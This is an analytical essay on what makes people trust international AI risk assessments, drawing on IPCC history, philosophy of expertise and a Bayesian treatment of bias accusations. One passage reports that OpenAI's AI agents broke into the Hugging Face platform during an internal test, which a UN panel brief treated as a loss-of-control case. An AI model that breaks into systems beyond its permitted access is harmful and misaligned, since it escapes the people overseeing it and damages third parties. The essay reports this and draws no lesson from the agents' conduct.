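# Public trust in international scientific assessments of advanced AI risks

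## The bodies that assess AI risk and what it means to trust them

International scientific assessments of advanced AI risks are reports in which experts from many countries review the existing research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to limit it. Governments have set up two since 2023. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel) belongs to the United Nations. Both follow a model that governments already use to assess climate change, the ozone layer, biodiversity and the causes of cancer.

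Neither body can compel anyone to act. Each offers a judgement about the evidence, which matters only if ministers, other scientists and ordinary citizens take it seriously. Critics of the older bodies have often tried to weaken a finding without disputing it, by attacking the people who wrote it or how they worked, and the AI assessments have begun to face the same kind of attack. The questions here are therefore what makes people believe such a body, how attacks affect that belief, and whether a body can write its rules so that attacks do less damage.

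### What a scientific assessment is

In 2007 the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, compared eight assessments of global environmental change. Their committee defined an assessment as a collective process in which experts "review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" to answer decision-makers' questions. Assessors read many reports of observations and experiments, some of which conflict, and decide what the evidence as a whole supports. The committee stressed that this takes deliberation rather than transcription. Assessors do not need to reach agreement, and the National Academies also credit good assessments with comparing rival claims directly and defining disagreements more sharply.

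Assessors, unlike advocates and regulators, are not supposed to argue for a predetermined conclusion or make binding rules. The current International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN AI Panel's mandate calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This limit is easier to state than to keep, because calling something a risk already suggests that somebody should act on it. The National Academies found that assessments which only describe the natural world can win trust more easily than assessments of impacts, which cannot avoid value judgements. The report and the panel both cover capabilities, harms and remedies together, so by that reasoning they have a harder job winning trust than a report on the chemistry of the ozone layer.

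Much of the evidence on trust comes from two older bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research on climate change, its impacts and ways to deal with it, and passes its findings to the countries in the UN climate treaty. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts to judge how strong the evidence is that a substance, occupation or habit can cause cancer.

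### The two AI assessments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version by 75 experts, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second, with more than 100 contributing experts, in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2026 edition narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright,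 which the first edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues present the narrower report as a complement to the UN's work.

Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN AI Panel to a recommendation by an advisory body of the Secretary-General, which spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a common factual basis. Member states founded the panel on 26 August 2025, when they adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The Assembly gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and asked them for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The members took office on 12 February 2026 and published a preliminary report on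 1 July. It covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The panel may also publish short thematic briefs between the annual reports.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The overlap brings experience, but the two bodies are not fully independent, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be. Damage to Bengio's reputation would also hurt both.

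### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The word "trust" is too vague to describe what an assessment body needs. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) divides it into three qualities: salience, credibility and legitimacy. The National Academies used the same three.

Credibility is how far an audience believes the findings are technically sound. Legitimacy is how far an audience believes the body is fair, unbiased and entitled to speak; people judge it by who did and did not take part, and by whether the body considered their interests. Salience is how relevant an audience finds the assessment to its own decisions. A forecast of total rainfall, however accurate, has little salience for a farmer who needs to know when the rain will start.

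All three are judgements that an audience makes, so different audiences can rate the same report differently. Cash and colleagues observe that the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe will judge by different standards. They add that people more readily find information credible or legitimate when others already do, which suggests that a good reputation can reinforce itself and, presumably, that a loss of reputation can too.

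They mainly argue that a body needs enough of all three at once, and that a serious lack of one can cancel the other two. Cash and colleagues' example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which is also one of the National Academies' eight cases. It addressed questions that the biodiversity treaty's member countries had little interest in, and those countries largely ignored the result. The early IPCC's founders put most of their effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries began to ask why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from the Third World.

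The evidence for this claim comes from case studies of subjects including water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. Such cases can show that an assessment failed and support a plausible argument about why, but they cannot show how much legitimacy is enough. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but do not claim to know where they lie. They also describe how a measure that raises one quality can lower another.

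Acceptance means either that an audience believes an assessment's findings or that it uses them in decisions. One can happen without the other, since a government may act on a report that most of its citizens have never heard of. Use in decisions is very hard to measure because, as the National Academies point out, economics and politics also influence decision-makers, and nobody can cleanly separate those influences from the effect of the assessment. Scholars study credibility, legitimacy and salience partly because they are easier to observe. These are proxies for influence, and a body could score well on all three without affecting any decisions.

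### Three audiences

The people who judge an assessment fall roughly into three groups: the public, governments and other experts. Other experts know the literature, so they can check the work and notice a missing study. They also recognise the names on the title page. The National Academies define credibility by the opinion of this group alone. The definition above is wider because members of the public also form a view of technical soundness, whether or not they can test it. Most of them will never open the document and will learn of it from a headline or from a politician who likes or dislikes it.

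Readers may also have different expectations of AI than experts do. *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The question was about AI, not any assessment of it, so it does not measure trust in either body. Still, a report that experts find balanced could seem complacent to many other readers.

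Governments want to know whether a report helps them and whether the process respected them, but they disagree about both. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel's members, the British representative asked them to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, a request that concerns credibility and legitimacy. The Chinese representative wanted capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, to be a "core issue", which mostly concerns salience. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

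The same step can therefore increase one audience's trust in a body and reduce another's. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes such a case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. It saw this as representation, but richer countries fervently opposed any channel through which a government might influence the science.

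### Five kinds of attack

An attack here means any public challenge, fair or not, to an assessment or the body behind it. There are five kinds, and the AI assessments have already faced most of them.

- An attack on procedure is a charge that the way experts made an assessment was improper, whatever they found. An American diplomat complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its panel, as the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported.
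- An attack on participants concerns the motives, ties, competence or conduct of the people involved. Ukraine's representative told the General Assembly that the expert whom Russia had nominated had a part in managing a state-owned bank, and spoke of a potential conflict of interest.
- An attack on the mandate denies that the body has any business with the subject. The American representative called the UN AI Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".
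- A rival assessment is a competing report that its sponsors produce to contradict or displace an existing one. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank, has published several on climate under the name "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change".
- Withdrawal of support means that a government stops nominating experts, paying or endorsing. A US Commerce Department official sat on the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024, but the United States is not among the nominating countries that Bengio and colleagues list in 2026.

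Only the rival assessment engages with the findings. A critic can challenge the mandate without reading the report, and a government can withdraw without giving a reason. These challenges also threaten different qualities. A challenge to the mandate threatens legitimacy. A challenge to procedure usually does too (the National Academies note that doubts about legitimacy mostly take the form of objections to process), but it can also damage credibility when people take a bad process as a sign of bad science. A rival assessment threatens credibility by making the experts look divided.

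Some attacks are also correct, or at least reasonable. In the panel's founding text, the UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, so it is reasonable to ask about a nominee's bank. The ability to withstand every such charge would protect a body but would not make it deserve more trust.

### Why AI is a hard case

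Most research on trust in assessments comes from climate science, public health and international organisations. AI differs from those fields in ways that weaken an assessor's position.

AI changes faster than anyone can review it. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts; the UN AI Panel has one year, and its thematic briefs get even less scrutiny. Despite the shorter cycle, findings still go out of date. In February 2026, on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The UN AI Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September,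 and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes Bengio as saying that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The two positions are compatible because the brief defines loss of control more broadly. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the brief says humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But a hostile reader could easily claim that Bengio had reversed his position within eight months.

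The evidence is also thin for the risks with the highest stakes. Bengio and colleagues rate the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures and one that waits for proof may act too late. Cash and colleagues observe that a source can earn credibility over time as users look back and ask whether the scientists got it right, but assessments cannot yet earn trust this way for forecasts of catastrophes that have not happened.

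Much of the evidence comes from the companies being assessed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and Oweke adds that industry funds much of AI research and steers it towards commercial uses. Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main post at a large American technology company. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 Safety Report. Company staff have knowledge that few others could give the assessors, but including them makes it easy for critics to allege a conflict of interest.

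The experts also disagree openly. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The contributors said they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". Cash and colleagues warn that people who dislike an assessment's implications will point to this sort of disagreement to question its credibility. Opponents of climate policy had to exaggerate the divisions among climate scientists to use that tactic, but opponents of the AI assessments can quote disagreements reported in the assessments themselves.

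## Why people judge the assessor when they cannot judge the science

When AI experts disagree openly, readers can rarely settle the matter by studying the research. The papers are technical, and people trained to judge them have less need of an assessment. Most readers instead judge the assessors, asking who they are and who pays them. Readers rely on the answers, so attacks on an assessment's procedures and participants are effective.

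Philosophers disagree about whether judging the assessor is a sound way to form a belief. John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds to think those reasons are good. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

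### Goldman's five cues

Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence that might favour one of them: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to novices because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A novice can still watch experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, since a practised debater can seem well informed without being so.

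Agreement and credentials both depend on the opinions of other experts, because a degree or professional licence means that established members of a field judged someone competent. Both are therefore weak evidence if the experts just copy one another.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives a novice a reason for caution, though it does not prove distortion, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Outsiders can hardly detect a bias that runs through a whole field, and such a bias also makes agreement among experts an unreliable cue, since the experts who confirm a finding share it.

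Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best cue. Novices can check it without knowing the subject, because some questions that only experts can answer at first become easy with time. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day will know. Someone who keeps giving right answers before others can check them must have some special knowledge. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.

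He did not claim that these cues would always suffice, and he described the novice's position as often daunting. The more recent *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical. It accepts that novices do even worse when they try to settle the disputed question themselves, but doubts that judging the testifiers will reliably lead them to a better justified belief.

### Anderson's test for citizens

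Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, recast the problem as one about democracy. If policy depends on science that voters cannot follow, they need some way to tell whom to trust. She looked for criteria that a person with a high-school education and access to the web could apply.

Her criteria rank expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists from other fields are some way up, and leaders of the relevant field are at the top. A novice can recognise these leaders by their major prizes and election to scientific societies. The weight of testimony rises most steeply from the level of people who regularly publish research in the field. Her separate criteria for honesty count against people who have conflicts of interest, use data selectively or make false accusations against opponents.

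Anderson also asks whether experts answer to their peers, which she calls epistemic responsibility. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from four-legged animals to whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not responded to the evidence.

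Finally, citizens need to know whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent or a few participants turn out to have made mistakes or behaved dishonestly.

Anderson applied the criteria to global warming by following the first results of a web search. They led her to the IPCC's 2007 report and to a survey of published climate papers, of which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The information was easy to find, but the exercise does not show that ordinary people find it or weigh it as a philosopher would. Anderson points out that American public opinion lagged well behind the scientists. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose testimony is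 inconvenient to their values.

### What a reader can check about an AI assessment

Individual expertise is the easiest of these cues to check. A short search turns up Yoshua Bengio's Turing Award, which puts him on the top rung of Anderson's ladder for computer science. The award is little evidence of how well he understands human rights or child safety, which the UN AI Panel also covers, so a conscientious reader would have to look up many of the other 39 members too. Credentials also don't settle questions on which well-qualified people disagree, such as how fast AI will advance.

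Readers can check only some of an expert's interests. Employers are usually public, as with the four panel members who work for large American technology companies. Grants, shares and consulting fees are harder to see. Candidates must disclose their interests to the United Nations, but the disclosures help outside readers only if someone publishes them. Since industry funds much of AI research, readers may also find no group of experts without industry funding for comparison. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical essay on experts with interests of their own, distinguishes between lacking good grounds to trust someone's sincerity and having good grounds to distrust it.

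Readers cannot easily tell from a finished report whether assessors answered their critics. They would need to see the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states sets the rules for reviewing drafts and handling conflicts of interest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own rules, with no guidance from governments or the founding resolution. How much outsiders can check will depend heavily on what the co-chairs and vice-chairs decide to make public.

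Readers can apply Anderson's consensus test to well-documented harms such as AI-generated media by looking for agreement among scientists. But on loss of control, where the evidence is still thin, her advice would be to suspend judgement. That may be right for a citizen deciding what to believe, but a government still has to decide what to do, and a fairly small chance of a very large harm can justify precautions. The test is also circular here, because Anderson counts reports by leading scientists as evidence of consensus. When critics attack the report itself, readers need other evidence that the field agrees.

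People could judge assessors by their past record, even though forecasts of catastrophe are untested. A claim about what AI systems will be able to do next year can be checked next year, much sooner than a projection of sea level in 2100. Assessors can build a record if they make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Warnings will remain hard to judge, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm can look mistaken afterwards.

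Few members of the public will check the assessors' backgrounds, so they rely largely on the journalists who report an assessment. The Reuters Institute (2026) discusses Anderson's criteria in a paper on journalism and expertise. One reporter can check forty biographies for a million readers, but those readers must then decide whether to trust the reporter.

### Trade-offs between credibility, legitimacy and salience

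Cash and colleagues advise securing enough credibility, legitimacy and salience at once, but this is hard because steps that raise one often lower another.

Making an assessment more salient to decision-makers can reduce its credibility. When they help choose the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but onlookers may suspect that politics shaped the answers too. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) mentions a water-planning tool whose close links to policy kept it highly relevant, although some of the groups concerned were dissatisfied with its credibility and legitimacy.

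Making an assessment more legitimate can make it less salient. The IPCC's scenarios of future emissions had to accommodate many conflicting views, which produced a large set of complicated storylines. Sarkki and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that fewer, simpler scenarios would have been more relevant and more credible but would have left out less typical viewpoints.

Making an assessment more legitimate can also make it less credible. At the IPCC, government delegates and scientific authors must agree on every sentence of a summary, a procedure called line-by-line approval. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the procedure with securing political support from 195 governments, but list among its drawbacks that it brings political negotiation into a scientific text. The UN AI Panel's founders gave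 governments a smaller role, so critics will find it harder to say that diplomats wrote its conclusions but easier to say that its members are accountable to no one.

These tensions can be managed. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the groundwater they shared, and scientists built the model under peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser carried requests and explanations between them. Cash and colleagues report that this arrangement achieved enough of all three qualities, while several water districts in Texas that lacked such connections made little progress. The UN AI Panel cannot easily copy this arrangement, because most of its audience will never meet a member or anyone who works with one.

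The evidence on trade-offs is also modest. Sarkki and colleagues relied on two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all with scientists and policy-makers who had worked on biodiversity. These people know where the tensions are, but their accounts are not enough to measure how much credibility an assessment loses for a given gain in legitimacy. Participants wanted assessments to be open about uncertainty but warned that vested interests might use that openness to discredit the science.

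### Countries differ in what they count as expertise

A design that suits one country may also fail in another. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff uses the title phrase for the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge, an idea she developed by comparing the United States, Britain and Germany. *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, the STEPS Centre's account of one of her talks, describes a comparison of how the three countries deal with objectivity, accountability and expertise, and stresses that she did not want to label any of them.

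Jasanoff's cases show that countries can share the same facts and still reach very different judgements. In January 2001, Britain's House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to endorse creating embryos for research, a step that the US House of Representatives rejected as contrary to public morality. As Jasanoff (2002) explains in *Citizens at Risk*, British policy already distinguished an embryo under 14 days old from a foetus or a human being, so the vote looked like a natural extension of settled rules. The example concerns ethics more than trust in experts, and it cannot prove that Britons and Americans pick experts differently. In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, Jasanoff argues that because of differences like these, scientific institutions alone cannot build agreement on climate change.

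The UN AI Panel must satisfy all these publics with one procedure. Some may look first for declared interests and open argument, others for eminent people or someone from their own region. Jasanoff also objects to explaining distrust as a lack of scientific knowledge, because that treats the public as incompetent. Someone who rejects an assessment may understand it well enough but judge the people behind it by a different standard.

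### How much a suspicion of bias should change belief

An attack on the assessors gives readers a reason to think the assessors fall short of whatever standard the readers apply. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a degree of belief, can then be used to calculate how much readers' confidence in the findings should change. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

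Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that some AI risk is serious. A panel would report "serious" with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not. The reader multiplies the chance of each possibility by the chance of getting that report:

- The risk is real and the panel says "serious": 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- The risk is not real and the panel says "serious": 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The two are equal, so a "serious" report raises belief from 20% to 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%.

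Suppose a critic says that the panel's members have built careers on warnings about AI, and the reader now sees a 50% chance that the panel would have said "serious" whatever the facts. If the risk is real, the chance of a "serious" report is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is not real, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. After the report, the reader's belief that the risk is real is (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27%. Before the criticism, a "serious" report was four times as likely if the risk was real as if it was not, but now it is only one and a half times as likely.

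Suppose instead that the critic points to panel members who work for AI companies, and the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel would have said "not serious" whatever the facts. A panel determined to reassure people would not have issued a warning, so the probability of a "serious" report is halved, to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the risk is real and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is not. The report is still four times as likely if the risk is real, so the reader's belief in the risk still rises to 50%.

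The suspicion does weaken a reassuring report. Without it, a "not serious" report would lower belief that the risk is real to (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), which is 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%. With it, the chance of a "not serious" report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is not, so belief falls only to 0.12 ÷ 0.84, or about 14%. The last row of the table adds a reader who suspects bias but does not know its direction.

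| What the reader suspects | Belief after "serious" | Belief after "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 6% |
| 50% chance that the panel always says "serious" | 27% | 6% |
| 50% chance that the panel always says "not serious" | 50% | 14% |
| 25% chance of each | 32% | 12% |

A charge of bias is therefore incomplete unless the critic says which way the bias runs. This can be hard to tell for the AI assessments. Company staff might play down the dangers of their products, or exaggerate them to make the technology look powerful. Researchers who study AI risk might overstate it. Goldman notes that a research community can exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its funding. The calculation also assumes that a panel is either wholly biased or not biased at all, when a real bias would more often influence a judgement than determine it. Experiments can test how readers respond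 to such charges.

### Why independent agreement counts for more

A second report can restore some of the lost belief if its panel worked independently of the first. For the reader who suspects nothing, belief is at 50% after one "serious" report. It rises to 80% if an equally good, independent panel also says "serious", but should stay at 50% if the second panel merely repeated the first.

Goldman calls a second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first if the second is just as likely to agree with the first's false claims as with the true ones. The second expert's agreement then adds no evidence, even if they agree only 40% of the time. It adds evidence only if they were more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one, which can happen when they work from separate evidence or study the first expert's reasoning critically enough to have a real chance of finding a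 mistake.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel are only partly independent of each other. Both involve Bengio, and both review much of the same research, some of it from the companies that build the systems, so a flawed company test could mislead both. Their agreement still adds something, because the panel's other members can challenge what Bengio and his earlier co-authors concluded. Agreement within each body also counts for less than the number of members suggests. The Safety Report has 100 or more contributors, but people in one field usually learn from the same few leaders. Independence also limits the damage from an attack, because a well-founded charge against a panel member who had no part in the Safety Report would not reduce that report's value.

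### When discounting is reasonable

Readers are right to discount a finding after an attack if the accusation is probably true, if the alleged bias would favour that finding, and if the people accused had enough influence to change it. One compromised member out of forty seldom has that much influence. If the reader in the example thinks it only 5% likely that the panel would say "serious" regardless of the evidence, their belief after reading the report is 46% instead of 50%. An attack on a chair who controls the final text deserves more weight.

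People often give a critic's motives too much weight. A rival government may expose a conflict of interest for selfish reasons, but the conflict is still real. Motives become relevant when readers cannot check the charge and have to take the critic's word for it.

Discounting a report becomes an error when the reader's belief in the risk drops below its starting point. A worthless report should leave that belief at the original 20%. A reader who goes lower is treating the panel's warning as evidence of safety, which makes sense only if the panel tends to report the opposite of the truth.

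Some readers also treat the finding itself as new evidence of bias, because a biased panel would have called the risk serious. The report should raise a reader's suspicion of bias from 50% to 76%, but the earlier calculation already includes that increase. A reader who repeats the calculation starting from 76% counts the same report twice and ends up with a 23% probability that the risk is serious, instead of 27%.

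Complaints about a panel's legitimacy are different from doubts about its accuracy. A panel that left out a region may have treated it unfairly, and that region's governments may reasonably refuse to let the report guide their decisions. But the omission should lower confidence in the findings only if the missing experts would have brought evidence or objections that the panel overlooked.

Accusations against a panel deserve the same scrutiny as its findings. Goldman uses rumours to show that a story becomes no more credible when more people repeat it without checking. If ten news outlets quote one critic's charge against a panel, there is still only one accusation. A reader who trusts the panel less with each report makes the same mistake as one who counts a hundred signatures as a hundred independent opinions.

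## Case histories: attacks on the climate panel

Critics have accused the IPCC of bias and bad procedure for three decades. Their charges varied greatly in how true they were, and enough documents survive to check some of them. In 1996 critics accused a scientist of improperly rewriting a chapter. In 2002 the United States helped replace the panel's chair after an oil company had asked for his removal. Later, the release of climate scientists' private emails and the exposure of a false claim about Himalayan glaciers came so close together that the United Nations asked for an outside review.

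### The rewriting of chapter 8

The IPCC's second assessment, published in 1996, was the first to conclude that people were probably changing the climate. It found, on the balance of evidence, "a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was in charge of chapter 8, which contained the supporting research. The finding was immediately important politically because countries in the UN climate treaty were about to meet in Geneva, and there were rumours that the United States would drop its opposition to binding limits on emissions.

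The Global Climate Coalition (1996), an energy-industry lobby group, made the first accusation in a nine-page paper that it sent to the press, "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". Santer described the paper in an email warning his colleagues on 3 June, *Revisions to Chapter 8* (1996). In *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996), published in the Wall Street Journal on 12 June, Frederick Seitz wrote that more than 15 sections of the chapter had been changed or removed after scientists accepted it at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. He quoted three missing passages, all of them cautious about blaming human activity, and wrote that Santer must presumably take the main responsibility. He argued that if the IPCC could not follow its own basic procedures, governments should abandon its work on climate science and look elsewhere for advice.

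Seitz was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which gave newspaper readers good reason to be impressed. But he was a physicist who did not work on climate, and he had not been in Madrid. Santer told Physics Today (1996) that Seitz had not contacted any of the chapter's lead authors or any IPCC official before publishing. Anderson's ranking of expertise would put Seitz below the people he accused, but readers would have to know his field to see that.

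Part of the charge was true. Santer did revise the chapter after Madrid, and nobody reviewed the final wording. It is less clear whether this broke the rules. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, examined the procedures and found that they neither allowed nor prohibited changes at that stage. Government delegates "approved" the short summary for policymakers line by line, but they only "accepted" the chapters, which meant trusting the authors to have dealt properly with the comments. The rules did not specify when an accepted chapter became final. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, had helped to draft the disputed text and had signed a letter defending Santer. His view that the authors behaved well is therefore unsurprising, but his admission that the rules had a gap deserves more weight.

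The journal Nature took a similar position in an editorial, calling the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false but conceding that the revisions might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions.

Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the Wall Street Journal on 25 June. They explained that the changes responded to written comments from governments, scientists and other organisations, and to points delegates had raised in Madrid. The US government had asked the IPCC not to finalise the chapters until after that meeting. The October draft had already included the conclusion that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", and about a fifth of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties. The scientists also claimed that the rules required the changes, but this overstated the rules' requirements.

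One harmless editorial decision had made the charge much easier to believe. Chapter 8 originally had summaries at the beginning and end, while the other chapters had one only at the beginning. Reviewers complained of repetition, so Santer cut the closing summary and moved about half of its content into another section. As RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, notes, the coalition could then accurately report that a statement had been removed, but leave out that the chapter covered the same issue elsewhere.

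The Wall Street Journal also weakened the replies to the accusation by cutting them before publication. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (American Meteorological Society and UCAR, 1996) reproduces the original letters and marks the cuts. The newspaper left out the names of Santer's 40 co-signatories. It printed less than half of a second letter, from the IPCC's chair and two other leaders, and dropped the part that explained how the review worked. In August Seitz repeated the accusation of "unauthorized rewriting", and Santer answered again in *Reply to Seitz letter in the August 13, 1996 issue*. Santer told Edwards and Schneider that the affair had kept him from his scientific work.

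No IPCC member country, including the 96 that sent delegates to Madrid, ever supported Seitz's objection. In *Peer Review*, a later chapter on the IPCC's procedures, Edwards calls the charges "demonstrably untrue". That seems right about the charges of deception and corruption, but Edwards's earlier analysis with Schneider shows that the complaint about procedure had some basis.

Schneider also recalled how a delegate changed his mind in Madrid. Kenya's representative had moved to drop chapter 8. The meeting's chair sent the objectors to work on the text with its authors, and the Kenyan, a trained scientist, spent much of the day asking about models and statistical tests. When Saudi Arabia, which had sent nobody to that session, objected again, the Kenyan told the full meeting that he was now satisfied with the chapter. This is one anecdote, paraphrased from memory by Schneider, who wanted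 the chapter to survive. It suggests that watching experts argue can win over someone who distrusts their conclusions, though few people will ever have the chance.

A largely false accusation helped bring about a useful reform when the IPCC revised its procedures in 1999. The revision created Review Editors, senior scientists who check that authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments.

### The removal of Robert Watson

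The next attack targeted the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had held the post since 1996. On 6 February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil faxed a memo to the White House. According to Climate Files, an online archive, the sender was Randy Randol, and his requests included changes to the American team working on the IPCC's third assessment and a delay to the proceedings.

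Randol accused Watson of using leaks of draft reports to further a "personal agenda", as The New York Times reported, and asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" He also wanted to keep supporters of the previous administration out of any decisions, according to CBS News. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and released it in April 2002 with *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move to Oust Top Scientist* (2002).

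Watson certainly spoke out. CBS News described him as an outspoken proponent of the idea that fossil fuels contribute to global warming, but that was close to the IPCC's own conclusion, and explaining the findings is part of the chair's job. Brown (2002), reporting for the Guardian, went further and called him a strong advocate of urgent action. A critic could fairly object to such advocacy from the head of a body that is supposed to leave policy to governments, but it would not show that Watson had distorted any report. Randol did not respond to The New York Times's request for comment on the more serious accusation, about leaks.

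The United States declined to renominate Watson, which led to what Brown described as the first contest for the post since the IPCC began. Lewis (2002) reported that each member country had one vote and that only India had put forward a candidate by the deadline of 15 March. On 19 April governments elected that candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, by 76 votes to 49. American diplomats had lobbied developing countries to vote against Watson, according to a Guardian report quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *Twenty years ago today Exxon got a top climate scientist sacked* (2022). Britain had argued for the two men to share the post.

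The result closely matched the memo's request. ExxonMobil may have changed United States policy, the United States may have changed some votes, and those votes may have decided the election, but the public record does not establish any of these steps. White House officials denied that the memo had any bearing on their decision. Developing countries also had their own reason to prefer Pachauri. One supporter told CBS News that they had put forward "a very strong candidate" for the first time and that it was time to give them a chance. *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that Pachauri said he learned of American support from the media.

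The vote also gave the panel an Indian chair, which could make it more legitimate to countries that had long felt excluded from it. But many scientists told The New York Times that Pachauri, an engineer and economist, lacked the necessary grounding in atmospheric science. The IPCC (2002) answered such doubts by presenting him as a world-class expert in economics and technology, and announced that Watson had pledged his support.

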